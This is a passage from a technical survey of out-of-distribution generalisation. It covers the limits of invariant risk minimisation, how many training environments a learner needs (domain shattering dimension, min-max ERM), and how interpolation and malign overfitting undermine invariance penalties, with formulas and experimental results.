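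Rosenfeld and colleagues build their predictor from balls in the space of environmental features. To keep the formulas short, let all environmental variances equal 1. A sample from a Gaussian in dₑ dimensions then lies about √dₑ from its mean. They place a ball of radius √(ε·dₑ), with ε slightly above 1, around each training mean μₑ, and another around −μₑ for the examples with label −1. The radius is slightly larger than a typical sample's distance from the mean, so together the balls contain nearly all the training data.

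The representation then follows a simple rule:

- Inside the balls, Φ(x) = (u, 0). The predictor sees only the invariant features and matches the optimal invariant predictor.
- Outside the balls, Φ(x) = (u, z). The predictor sees everything and uses the weights that ERM would have chosen.

One linear classifier serves both regions, because its weights on the environmental features have nothing to act on inside the balls.

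The share of training data outside the balls is at most

exp( −dₑ · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8 ).

For ε = 1.5, the minimum is 0.25. With 100 environmental features, the bound on the share of examples outside the balls is exp(−3.125), or about 0.04. The bound is loose, since the true share is below 0.1%. With 1,000 features, the bound is exp(−31.25), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so a learner would need more than 30 trillion training examples, on average, to see one outside the balls.

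This behaviour adds little to the IRM penalty. If p is the bound on the share of data outside the balls, the penalty shrinks in proportion to p², whereas any reduction in training risk from using the environmental features there shrinks only in proportion to the share itself. In high dimensions, the two-part predictor can therefore score better on the penalised objective than the optimal invariant predictor. Adding training environments adds balls but doesn't change the rule outside them.

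In a target whose mean is far enough from all the balls, nearly every input falls outside, and the predictor becomes ERM. The required distance from each μₑ and each −μₑ is (√ε + δ)√dₑ, for some δ > 0. The share of target inputs that still land inside a ball is then at most

q = 2E · exp(−δ²) / (δ√π).

With ten training environments and δ = 3, q is about 0.0005.

To push the error rate above 97.5% − q, the theorem needs more than distance. ERM's weights on the environmental features must suit every training environment reasonably well. The target mean must also be a reversed combination of the training means, −Σ αₑμₑ, that is large enough for the misleading features to outweigh the invariant ones:

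Σ αₑ‖μₑ‖² ≥ ( ‖m‖²/s² + |β₀|/2 + σ_ERM ) / (1 − γ).

Here β₀ is the prior log-odds of the labels, which is zero when the labels are equally common, and σ_ERM is the standard deviation of ERM's score for a given label. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how far ERM's weights fall short of the best weights for the training environment they suit least.

These conditions exclude the most obvious reversal, where the target mean is exactly −μₑ for one of the training environments. The target inputs then fall inside the balls, where the predictor ignores the environmental features and performs well. The predictor fails only if the reversed mean also puts the inputs outside the balls, such as a much larger mean or a new mixture.

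Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM is safe in the non-linear case only if the training environments roughly cover the possible targets, and that ERM would then do about as well. This seems too pessimistic about what training does. The theorem proves that a bad solution exists and can score well, but not that gradient descent finds a rule that switches at the surface of a thousand-dimensional ball. It does show that a low IRM penalty alone doesn't guarantee that a model will work in a new environment, even with an enormous amount of data.

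### Assumptions that lower the number of environments

IRM uses only the best classifier in each environment and ignores other differences between environments that could identify the environmental features. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) also uses the variances. In the linear Gaussian model, the covariance of the inputs for a given label is the sum of an invariant part and an environmental part, and only the environmental part is scaled by σₑ². Subtracting one environment's covariance from another's cancels the invariant part and leaves exactly the directions of the environmental features. Two environments are enough, however large dₑ is, as long as their variances differ. In the worked case above, the variances are equal, so the subtraction gives zero and cannot identify these directions.

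Having more classes can also reduce the number of environments needed. With k classes, each environment supplies up to k different means instead of one mean and its mirror image. Wang and colleagues prove that about dₑ/k + 1 environments are then enough, so a problem with ten classes and 100 environmental features would need about 11 environments instead of 101.

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that environmental features vary equally in all directions. In its model, the covariance of these features has a random component that differs between environments. The algorithm splits the environments into small groups and uses a new group in each round. It keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances, for a given label, match across the group. Invariant features always match, so the algorithm keeps them. A combination of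 environmental features may match in one group by coincidence, but it is unlikely to match again in the next.

Each round removes at least about half of the remaining environmental dimensions, so removing 1,000 takes roughly ten rounds. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of dₑ, up to smaller factors. Chen and colleagues prove that even with this extra variation, IRM can still accept a feature made entirely of environmental features when there are dₑ environments or fewer. In simulations with three invariant and 32 environmental features, and between three and 15 environments, their algorithm had the highest test accuracy.

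The assumption about random covariances reduces the number of environments needed. Under that assumption, another algorithm needs only a constant number, but Chen and colleagues call that algorithm "extremely brittle" because it depends so heavily on the model. Their own guarantee still requires linear data and a known number of invariant features.

Some problems can't be solved with any number of training environments. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two features that are each 0 or 1 in training. The invariant feature always equals the label, and the environmental feature equals the label more than half of the time, at a rate that varies between environments. Consider a classifier that gives the invariant feature weight 1 and the environmental feature weight 0.5, and predicts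 label 1 when the total is at least 0.75. It makes no mistakes on any of the four possible training inputs, so it is optimal in every training environment if the loss counts mistakes. But if the environmental feature is 2 in the target environment, the total is at least 1 and the classifier always predicts label 1.

Adding environments of the same kind, even infinitely many, does not rule out the memorising classifier, because it is right in all of them. Ahuja and colleagues therefore add an *information bottleneck*, a constraint that favours representations carrying less information. In this example, the invariant feature takes two values and predicts the label as well as the weighted total, which takes four, so the constraint selects the invariant feature.

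The guarantee still holds only if the invariant features' values in the target environment also appeared in training. Ahuja and colleagues prove that without this overlap, no algorithm can guarantee success in linear classification, because several labelling rules fit the training data equally well but disagree about the new values. Linear regression does not need the overlap, since a straight line fitted in one region determines its values everywhere else.

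Combining compression with invariance can help trained networks too. Li and colleagues used a ten-digit version of Colored MNIST in which each digit has its own colour. The colour always matches the digit in one training environment, matches it at least 90% of the time in the other, and is random in the target environment. ERM's accuracy in the target environment was 11.16%, close to guessing, and IRM's was 57.98%. Their method, which combines an invariance term with a compression term, reached 74.23%. Accuracy fell to 69.52% without the invariance term and to 66.93% without the compression term.

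But compression can favour the wrong feature. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) states the assumption this approach needs, which is that invariant features vary less than pseudo-invariant ones once the label is known. That is plausible for clean digits with noisy colours. It is false in the original Colored MNIST, because colour agrees with the label more often than shape does in both training environments. On that dataset, the method scored 17.5% in the target environment and IRM scored 16.5%. The experimenters chose the settings using validation data from the training environments, where relying on colour improves the score.

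On a linear task in the same experiments, the number of environments mattered far more than the compression. With three environments, IRM and the compressed version both scored 52%, barely better than guessing. With six, they scored 86% and 84%, although the results varied widely between runs.

### When the test for invariance is too weak

More environments help only if the learner's test distinguishes the good solution from the bad one, and the rescaling test in IRMv1 sometimes doesn't. In the two-bit problem described earlier, it accepts a predictor that relies on colour even more than ERM does. Kamath and colleagues show that this predictor remains preferred however many training environments are added, if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each.

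The reason is visible in the equation behind the test. For squared error, the derivative that must equal zero is

E[ (Φ(X) − Y) · Φ(X) ].

For a fixed predictor, this expression is a linear function of colour's error rate, so if it is zero at two error rates, it is zero at all of them. A predictor that passes the test in two different environments therefore passes it in every environment, including the target, and a third environment gives the test no new information. Among predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically, four pass everywhere: the correct one, the one that always outputs zero, and two that use colour.

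A predictor can pass in every training environment and still have a different loss in each. One of the colour-using predictors has the lowest loss when colour is usually right, so the learner picks it. The learner would choose shape instead only if colour's average error rate in training were between about 29% and 71%. In this case the accepted predictor gives the same yes-or-no answers as shape does, so only its confidence is wrong. Its confidence is too high when colour agrees with shape and too low when it doesn't.

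The exact invariance condition does much better on this problem, where any two different environments are enough to identify the invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues prove a similar result for any finite set of inputs and labels. Almost any two environments are enough, provided the probabilities are analytic (very smooth) functions of some underlying parameter. This is consistent with the Gaussian theorem because a finite set of inputs can be grouped into feature values in only finitely many ways, which makes an accidental match unlikely, whereas there are infinitely many directions for a Gaussian feature and one of them will fit. If the probabilities are merely continuous in the parameter, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the relation can change outside the range they cover.

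Exact conditions can also fail because of small sampling errors. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which the rescaling test recovers the right predictor, and shifted the error rates of shape and colour by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. The exact version of the test then produced the predictor that always outputs zero. A penalty of moderate weight is less sensitive to such errors, but there is no principled rule for choosing the weight.

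A learner can also apply invariance to the wrong property. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies a training objective that rewards representations for spreading the data out while packing each class into its own compact subspace. The paper adds a requirement, modelled on IRM, that one linear transformation of the features must be optimal for this objective in every training environment.

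In their model, a stable feature always equals the label, and an environmental feature disagrees with the label with probability δ, which varies between environments. A representation that uses only the environmental feature meets the new requirement exactly, for any number of environments. It also approaches the best possible value of the objective as δ approaches zero. A classifier trained on this representation with δ = 1% has a 99% error rate when the relation reverses. The reversal doesn't change the objective, because the two classes swap places but remain equally well separated.

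This is a weaker result than the failure of IRM in the Gaussian model. The stable feature still gives a strictly higher value of the objective whenever δ is between 0 and 1, so a learner that optimised exactly would avoid the error. The ordinary IRM constraint would also reject the environmental feature if δ differed between environments, provided the loss rewards accurate probabilities. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on data where 95% of waterbirds appeared on water, and it classified only 10.90% of waterbirds on land backgrounds correctly. But they used the original objective, without the invariance requirement.

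They also give a sufficient condition. If the classes keep the same proportions in two environments, and the feature distribution of each class changes by at most ρ in total variation distance, then the error rate of any fixed classifier changes by at most ρ. In the example with δ = 1%, the reversal changes each class's distribution by 0.98, and the error rate rises by exactly that amount, from 1% to 99%.

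## How many environments must a learner see?

In the Gaussian model, having more environments than environmental features protects against the worst target that the model allows. People who deploy a classifier often want something less demanding, such as good results at nearly every camera in a region. To study this, we can treat environments as random draws from a population, just as ordinary learning theory treats examples. A million pictures from one camera then count as one draw, and the question is how many draws a learner needs.

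Suppose a single classifier, fixed in advance, recognises animals well unless there is snow on the ground. If it works at all of ten randomly chosen cameras, we can be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than 26% of the cameras in the population. If it works at all of 200, that figure drops to 1.5%. The classifier may still be useless in snow, but cameras that see snow are probably rare.

A learner searches through many predictors for one that does well in the training environments. The more predictors it can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them does well in those environments and badly in new ones. A learner with more capacity to memorise environments must therefore see more of them.

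### The domain shattering dimension

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) defines a measure of this capacity using an error threshold τ and a margin α. A predictor passes in an environment if its error there is below τ − α and fails if its error is above τ. With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, for example, an error below 0.2 is a pass, an error above 0.3 is a fail, and an error between the two is neither.

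A set of environments is *shattered* if, for every subset of it, the learner has a predictor that passes in every environment in the subset and fails in the rest of the set. The *domain shattering dimension*, written d, is the size of the largest shattered set.

To shatter three hospitals, a learner needs at least eight predictors, one for each combination of passes and fails. Suppose it trains on two of the hospitals and finds a predictor that passes in both. The learner has one such predictor that also passes in the third hospital and another that fails there, so passing in the first two is no evidence about the third. If every predictor that passes in those two also passed in the third, the hospitals would not be shattered, and two training environments would be enough.

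The classifier w(e, ψ) from earlier, which recognises the environment and applies a separate rule in each, is the extreme case. If the learner can choose every rule independently, it can pass or fail in any combination of environments, so the dimension is as large as the number of environments the classifier can recognise.

### Minimising the worst training error

Dwork and colleagues assume that some available predictor has an error comfortably below τ − α in every environment of the population, but they assume nothing about how the environments are related. They aim to find a predictor whose error exceeds τ in at most a small fraction γ of those environments.

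ERM can select a predictor that fails in many environments, even when the learner has only two options. Suppose one predictor has an error of 0.3 in every environment, while the other has an error of 0 in half of them and 0.5 in the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25, although it is no better than guessing in half of the environments. Training on more environments only makes ERM more likely to select it. This failure is not distribution memorisation, because it already occurs in the training environments, where pooling the data hides it.

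*Min-max ERM* instead picks the predictor whose worst training environment is least bad:

minimise over h the maximum over training environments e of R̂ᵉ(h),

where R̂ᵉ(h) is the error rate of h on the sample from e. In the example, it compares 0.3 with 0.5 and chooses the uniform predictor. It goes wrong only if every training environment comes from the half where the other predictor is perfect, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024 with ten environments.

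For n training environments, with enough data from each to estimate the errors accurately, Dwork and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen predictor has an error above τ in at most a fraction

O( (d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n )

of the population. The proof treats each environment as a single example. A predictor gives an environment the label 0 if it passes there, 1 if it fails, and no label in between. Min-max ERM returns a predictor that labels every training environment 0, and the theorem bounds how many new environments it can label 1. This is ordinary learning theory one level up, except for the missing labels. They make it harder to count the distinct ways in which the predictors can label n environments. The count is about n to the power d log n instead of n to the power d, and the bound has an extra logarithm as a result.

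No method can do much better in general. The lower bound starts from d shattered environments and gives each one a counterpart, which mixes an easy environment, where every predictor is right, with a copy of the original whose labels are flipped. A coin toss decides whether the population contains the original or its counterpart. Some available predictor suits every possible outcome of the d tosses, so the task is feasible. But no predictor does well in both an environment and its counterpart, so a learner that has not seen which one is present must guess. If these environments are also rare, most of them will be missing from a small training set. The proof gives

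n ≥ d/(16γ),

for an error threshold slightly stricter than τ. With d = 10, failing in at most 1% of environments takes at least 63 training environments.

The two bounds match up to a constant and a factor of log² n, which is close by the standards of learning theory, but the gap is very large in practice. If the unspecified constant in the upper bound were 1, guaranteeing the same 1% would take about 140,000 environments.

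### Why the dimension is not exact for every family

The lower bound applies to the family of possible environments after the counterparts and the easy environment have been added. No such bound can hold for every family without additions. If the environments in a known family share no inputs, each input identifies its environment, so a learner designed for that family can apply the best rule for each environment. It needs no training environments, even if d is very large.

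Recognising the environment is harmless here because the learner also knows the right rule for every environment it might meet. The counterparts prevent the learner from telling which rule applies from an input, because each has the same inputs as the original but the opposite labels.

### The relation to VC dimension

The *VC dimension*, V, is the classic measure of capacity for learning from a single distribution. It is the largest number of inputs that the available predictors can label in every possible way. For example, predictors that assign label 1 only to numbers above some threshold have V = 1, because they can give a single number either label but cannot give the smaller of two numbers label 1 and the larger label 0. The number of examples needed to learn from one distribution is roughly proportional to V.

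Dwork and colleagues prove that d is at most of order V log(1/α). They replace each of the d shattered environments with a finite sample large enough to reproduce the errors to within α/2. Predictors with different patterns of passes and fails must then label at least one sampled input differently. There are 2ᵈ patterns, and V limits the number of possible labellings, so it also limits d. If V is finite, a finite number of environments is therefore enough.

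The value of d can exceed V, even when V is 1. In an environment where the correct labels alternate along the number line, a threshold's error rises and falls slightly as the threshold moves to the right, so successive thresholds alternately pass and fail. Other environments can have other patterns, and together they can produce every combination of passes and fails. The margin must be small because the differences in error are tiny. This construction shatters four environments with α = 0.01 and seven with α = 0.001.

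For similar environments, d can be far smaller than V. Suppose 1,000 hospitals fall into five groups, and any predictor with an acceptable error at one hospital has nearly the same error at the central hospital of that group. Then d is at most five, whatever V is. A bound based on d may therefore be useful for large neural networks, whose VC dimension is so high that a bound based on V is useless. But d is also hard to compute, so it is hard to determine how many hospitals a given network needs.

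### When an adversary chooses the environments

Assuming that environments are drawn at random is convenient but may be unrealistic, because the hospitals that share data tend to be large and well funded, while those that need the model may be small and remote. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) let an adversary choose both the training environments and the target. No learner can guarantee low error on the target in this setting. For example, if all the training hospitals are identical and the target is very different, the data contain nothing useful about the target.

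They therefore set a relative goal. They assume that some available predictor has an error of at most a in every training environment, and they choose a somewhat larger threshold b. The *benchmark set* contains every predictor whose error is at most b in all of the training environments. The learner must satisfy

target error ≤ (highest target error of any predictor in the benchmark set) + ε

for every possible target. Competing with the worst survivor sounds unambitious, but without assumptions about the target the training data give no reason to prefer one survivor to another. If the available predictors include the one from Proposition 1 that adds 2v(x) to every score, it belongs to the benchmark set, and the guarantee allows an error rate of at least 1/2.

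With n training environments, the total number of labelled examples needed in the worst case is, up to logarithmic factors,

b/(b − a)² · n · (V + log(1/δ)).

The product nV is surprising because the number of examples needed to do well in the n training environments grows only as n + V. The proof constructs a case that requires the extra examples. One predictor is good in every environment, and the others form n groups, with group i slightly too inaccurate only in training environment i. In the target environment, the good predictor is always right and the others are wrong half of the time. Only data from environment i can rule out group i, and ruling out each group takes on the order of V examples.

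The learner needs far fewer examples if the benchmark set may also include predictors that exceed b in a small fraction γ of the training environments. The factor n then becomes 1/γ. A predictor outside this relaxed set fails in more than γn environments, so the learner can catch it by testing a random selection of environments. For example, suppose a = 0.05, b = 0.1 and V = 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the strict version needs about 200,000 examples for 50 environments and two million for 500. With γ = 0.1, the relaxed version needs about 40,000 in both cases. However, the relaxed set is larger, so its worst member may do worse in the target.

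The relaxed version also improves the earlier result for random environments. With constant error margins, min-max ERM as originally analysed needs on the order of nV labelled examples, while the new method needs about V/γ. The number of environments must still grow with d, and the predictor may fail in an additional fraction γ of new environments.

A hospital could also label a few of its own cases. *Rural Readiness* proves that, in the worst case, this does not reduce the amount of training data needed from other hospitals. The local sample helps only once it has on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, which is enough to learn from that hospital alone. For V = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is about 40,000 examples, again ignoring constants. The theorem concerns a specially constructed set of predictors, so fine-tuning a medical model on local data may still help.

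### When average error is enough

If the goal is a low average error over the population, ERM is hard to beat. Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, compare it with the best available predictor, given m examples from each of n random environments. For typical sets of predictors, the difference in average error is at most of order

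1/√(mn) + 1/√n.

More examples per environment shrink only the first term. With ten environments and 1,000 examples from each, the terms are 0.01 and 0.32, before constants. A 2024 revision adds a lower bound of the same order that holds for every method. In the hardest case, each environment contains only one input, repeated, so a whole environment gives no more information than a single example.

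These results assume that an input has the same label probabilities in every environment, which is false in Colored MNIST. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022), the first version of the same work, proves that the upper bound for ERM holds without this assumption. ERM still fails badly on Colored MNIST because the target is not a random draw from a population that mostly resembles the training environments. If colour predicted the label correctly in most of the population, a predictor with the lowest average error ought to use it, and would fail wherever the relation reversed.

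A low average error limits how common such failures are. Li and colleagues calculate this limit with a variant of Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the average error and its standard deviation across environments. If both are 5%, the error is below 27% in at least 95% of environments.

Under stronger assumptions, a single environment can be enough. Gouk and colleagues prove that the 1/√n term disappears if the labelling rule is the same everywhere and no input is more than ρ times as likely in one environment as in another. The remaining error is then at most (ρ − 1) times the training error, plus a term that shrinks with the total number of examples. If the available predictors include the true labelling rule, the learner will find it given enough data from one environment.

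But ρ can be very large. In the earlier example with the feature |x| and ε = 0.01, inputs above 2 are 98 times as common in the target as in training, and the predictor's error rate rose by the same factor.

Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, even though their environments also share the same inputs. They prove that in the hardest case, getting within ε of the lowest possible average error takes a number of environments proportional to 1/ε², even with unlimited data from each. Halving the excess error therefore takes four times as many environments. Their result differs because each environment has its own labelling, which is a noisy version of the one that the population favours. Learning the favoured labels is like finding out which way a coin is biased, where each environment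 is one toss and more data from it only gives a closer look at that toss.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of domain-generalisation methods to benchmarks having too few environments. The seven datasets in DomainBed, the collection that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used, have between three and six each. To test the effect of adding more, Wang and colleagues generated versions of Colored MNIST, choosing at random for each environment how often colour predicted the label correctly, from always to never. In the target environment, colour predicted the label correctly half of the time, and a model that relies on shape can reach at most 75% accuracy.

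| Training environments | ERM accuracy in the target | IRM accuracy in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% |
| 48 | 73.9% | 72.2% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% |

Most of ERM's improvement came from the first few extra environments. The experiment is a favourable case because colour is as likely to mislead as to help across the population, so its effect cancels out in the pooled data when there are enough environments. If colour had been right 70–90% of the time in every environment, adding more would only have reinforced ERM's reliance on colour over shape. The experiment supports collecting more environments when a shortcut helps in some and misleads in others, but it provides little evidence about populations where the shortcut usually works.

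### The size of the differences

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, object that a shortage of environments cannot explain why ERM sometimes works well with only a few. They argue that large differences between the training environments also matter. In one experiment, they used two training environments and varied how often colour indicated the correct label in the second. In the target environment, colour indicated the correct label 10% of the time.

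| Colour right in the two training environments | ERM accuracy in the target | IRM accuracy in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 28.3% | 15.2% |
| 90% and 50% | 49.5% | 57.4% |

The effect is large, but ERM improved because colour's average accuracy fell from 85% to 70%, below the 75% that shape achieves. The difference between the environments cannot be the cause, because ERM pools their data. Mixing equal amounts of data from environments where colour is right 90% and 50% of the time gives the same distribution as pooling two environments where it is right 70% of the time.

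The same problem affects their regression experiment, in which one input is a noisy copy of the quantity to be predicted. Zheng and Teng compare three environments, where the variance of that noise is 1, 2 and 3, with thirty, where it runs from 1 to 30. ERM comes much closer to the true model with thirty. But the weight it puts on the noisy copy depends only on the average variance. That weight is 0.33 with the three environments and 0.06 with the thirty, and thirty identical environments with a variance of 15.5 would also give 0.06. (Their theorems don't settle the matter either. They present upper bounds on error but rely on Fano's lemma, which gives lower bounds.)

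The argument is sounder for methods that compare environments. IRM gained 42 points from the change, twice as many as ERM, though some of that is probably because colour predicted the label less accurately on average. Larger differences between environments make it easier to tell from a finite sample that the link between colour and label is unstable, but the differences have to be in the right feature. For example, two cameras can differ greatly in lighting and have the same misleading background.

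### Which assumptions matter

The theoretical results give such different numbers mainly because they define success differently and allow different things to vary.

| Work | How the environments arise | Label probabilities for a given input | What the learner must achieve | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwork and colleagues (2025) | Random draws | May vary | An error below τ in nearly every environment | A number of environments that grows with d |
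| *Rural Readiness* | An adversary chooses them | May vary | An error close to that of the worst surviving predictor, or lower | About nV examples, or V/γ in the relaxed version |
| Gouk and colleagues | Random draws | The same everywhere | A low average error | About 1/ε² environments, or one if ρ is bounded and the true rule is available |
| Wang and colleagues | Random draws | Vary | A low average error | At least about 1/ε² environments in the hardest case |

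The assumption that environments are drawn at random is the one most likely to fail in practice, and the training data alone cannot confirm it. Beery and colleagues' camera traps all stood in the American Southwest, so they are at best a random sample of cameras there, and the formulas in the table do not extend their results to a Norwegian forest. Even when the assumption holds, a few environments support only weak conclusions. If colour is a reliable guide in two randomly drawn environments, we can be 95% confident only that it is unreliable in fewer than 78% of the population of environments.

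## Does fitting every training example exactly make a model rely on environment-specific features?

It can, and it can also stop an invariance penalty from working. A large network can often *interpolate*, meaning it fits every training example correctly. It may do this by using an environmental feature wherever that gives the right answer and memorising the exceptions one by one. This sample memorisation removes the training errors that would otherwise have discouraged distribution memorisation. The training loss then falls to almost zero, and nothing pushes the network towards the invariant feature.

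### Memorising the exceptions

Many of the experiments use Waterbirds, a dataset with 4,795 training images made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, but a few appear on the other background. The combinations of bird and background define four groups, and *worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. All four groups occur in training, so this is a milder test than a new camera or hospital. However, if a target environment only mixes the groups in new proportions, the model's accuracy there cannot be lower than its worst-group accuracy.

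Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes on Waterbirds and CelebA in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people in the dataset are men. The researchers gave the rare groups extra weight in the loss so that all four groups counted equally.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
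|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Interpolating networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Interpolating models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The larger models had a lower average error but did much worse on the rare groups. They fitted the rare training images perfectly but failed on new images of the same kind.

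Without extra weight on the rare groups, models of every size did badly on them. Interpolation therefore did more to cancel the benefit of weighting than to cause the poor performance. Weights matter when a model has to accept more errors in one group to reduce errors in another, which a model that fits every training example doesn't have to do. For linear models with logistic loss, gradient descent on separable data converges to the maximum-margin classifier whatever the weights are.

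Many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours those that memorise few examples. One of their simulations has 3,000 examples, 90% of which follow the environmental pattern. The 100 invariant features are so noisy that even their average gives the wrong label 16% of the time, so a model that relies on them must memorise about 480 examples. The environmental features are much less noisy, and a model that relies on them must memorise only the 300 examples that break the pattern. If half of the examples broke the pattern, that model would have to memorise 1,500, and relying on the invariant features would require less memorisation. Consistent with this, large models beat small ones in the simulations when examples that followed the pattern and examples that broke it were equally common.

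This suggests removing examples from the larger groups. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the images. A large network trained on those images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on the full dataset.

### The malign-overfitting theorem

Sagawa and colleagues also prove that the largest-margin classifier can fail in this way, but their proof doesn't rule out success by another interpolating method. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some problems no interpolating method can succeed. The title plays on "benign overfitting", in which a model fits even the noise in its training data and still predicts well on new data from the same distribution.

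In their model, the labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and an input with label y is drawn from

x ~ N( y·μ_c + y·θ·μ_s, σ²I ).

The core direction μ_c is the same in every environment. The spurious direction μ_s is perpendicular to it, and its link to the label depends on θ, which lies between −1 and 1. The first training environment has θ₁ = 1 and the second has some other value θ₂. The learner gets N₁ labelled examples from the first and N₂ from the second, N in total, and knows which environment each came from. The input dimension d is greater than N. The *robust error* of a linear classifier w is its highest error rate over all values of θ, including −1, where the spurious direction points to the wrong label.

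A classifier separates the data with normalised margin γ if, for every training example,

y(w·x)/‖w‖ > γ√(σ²d).

The square root is roughly the length of an input, so γ measures how far the examples lie from the decision boundary relative to their length.

Now fix any sample sizes above 65, any target error ε > 0 and any positive margin γ up to 1/(4√N). With some restrictions on θ₂, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension for which each of these statements holds with probability at least 99%:

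- A certain non-interpolating algorithm finds a classifier with robust error below ε.
- Interpolation is easy. Multiplying each input by its label and averaging gives a classifier with a margin above 1/(4√N).
- Any classifier that a learning algorithm produces from the data has a robust error of at least 1/2 if it separates the data with margin γ.

The last statement assumes the two directions are random, since an algorithm with μ_c built in would succeed. The classifier w = μ_c is invariant and, in these problems, very likely to fit every training example. A good interpolating classifier therefore exists, but no algorithm can reliably find it from the training data.

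### Why the margin brings in the spurious direction

The error rate of w in an environment with parameter θ is

Q( (w·μ_c + θ w·μ_s) / (σ‖w‖) ),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Suppose w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c, and w·μ_c is positive. At θ = −1 the numerator is then zero or negative, so the error rate is at least 1/2. The proof shows that a margin of γ forces w to overlap this much with μ_s.

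We can write any linear classifier as a weighted sum of the training examples plus a part perpendicular to all of them. The data give no clue to where μ_c and μ_s point within that perpendicular space. In high dimensions, a blind guess is almost perpendicular to both, with an overlap that shrinks like 1/√d. The perpendicular part therefore has almost no effect, and it is enough to study

w = Σᵢ βᵢ yᵢ xᵢ.

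The noise vectors of different examples are also nearly perpendicular to each other, and the signals they share are weak. To fit example i with a margin, the classifier has to rely mainly on that example's own noise, so βᵢ must be positive and not too small. But every example from the first environment also contains a copy of μ_s, and the N₁ positive weights add these copies up. For a w of length 1, the weights in the first environment sum to at least the order of N₁γ, while those in the second can sum to at most the order of √N₂. This gives

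(w·μ_s)/(w·μ_c) ≥ roughly (‖μ_s‖²/‖μ_c‖²) · N₁γ/√N₂.

Wald and colleagues choose the spurious signal strong enough, relative to the core signal, to bring the right-hand side up to 1.

### A two-stage algorithm that succeeds

To cancel μ_s, a classifier has to give some examples zero or negative weight. Suppose θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.5. Multiplying each input by its label and averaging gives about μ_c + μ_s in the first environment and μ_c + 0.5μ_s in the second. Subtracting half of the first average from the second leaves about 0.5μ_c, with no spurious part. This gives the first environment's examples negative weights, and their own noise outweighs the weak core signal, so the classifier gets them wrong. An interpolating classifier has to get every training example right, so it cannot use these weights.

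The algorithm of Wald and colleagues finds this combination in two stages:

1. Split each environment's data in half. From the first halves, compute one average per environment, w₁ and w₂.
2. On the second halves, choose two numbers v₁ and v₂ for the score (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂)·x. Examples with label +1 must have the same average score in both environments. Among the choices that satisfy this, take the one whose scores agree best with the labels.

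With unlimited data, the condition in the second stage becomes v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0, which in the example gives v₁ = −0.5 and v₂ = 1. With finite data, it holds approximately. The second stage uses examples the first stage never used, and it cannot memorise them because it fits only two numbers. The rest of the proof bounds the sampling error and shows that enough of μ_c remains after the subtraction, which requires θ₁ and θ₂ to differ.

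### What happened to the penalties in practice

Wald and colleagues simulated this model with 800 examples from an environment with θ = 1 and 100 from one with θ = 0, repeating each run 15 times. They compared ERM with five methods designed for robustness or invariance, including IRMv1. In low dimensions, these methods had clearly lower robust error than ERM. Above roughly 100 dimensions, the models began to interpolate, and their advantage over ERM faded as the dimension grew. IRMv1 ended up almost identical to ERM. The two-stage algorithm did not interpolate and stayed robust.

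IRMv1's penalty loses its effect once a model classifies every training example correctly. The penalty is the squared derivative of each environment's risk with respect to a multiplier on the model's scores. With logistic loss, a correctly classified example with score m in favour of its label contributes −m/(1 + eᵐ) to that derivative, which is −0.27 for m = 1 but only −0.0005 for m = 10. The model can therefore reduce the penalty to almost nothing in every environment by scaling up its scores, whichever features it uses.

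The Waterbirds experiment used a linear classifier on random features computed from a pretrained network, with a penalty for missing positive examples at different rates on the two backgrounds. The penalty narrowed the gap between these rates on test images until the classifier had around 1,000 features, at which point training error reached zero and the penalty stopped working. In a two-stage version, the same penalty narrowed the gap by 20% on average, whatever the number of features. This supports the theory, but the improvement is modest and the experiment only tested backgrounds seen in training, not a new environment.

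### Memorisation-aware training

Fitting every training example exactly does not make a model rely on environment-specific features when the inputs contain no individual details it could use to memorise them. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, give an example with only four distinct inputs, two shapes on two backgrounds, where shape determines the label. The largest-margin classifier fits all four and ignores the background. When real handwritten digits replace the two shapes, the classifier uses the background, and its accuracy under a reversed background falls as the correlation between background and label in training gets stronger.

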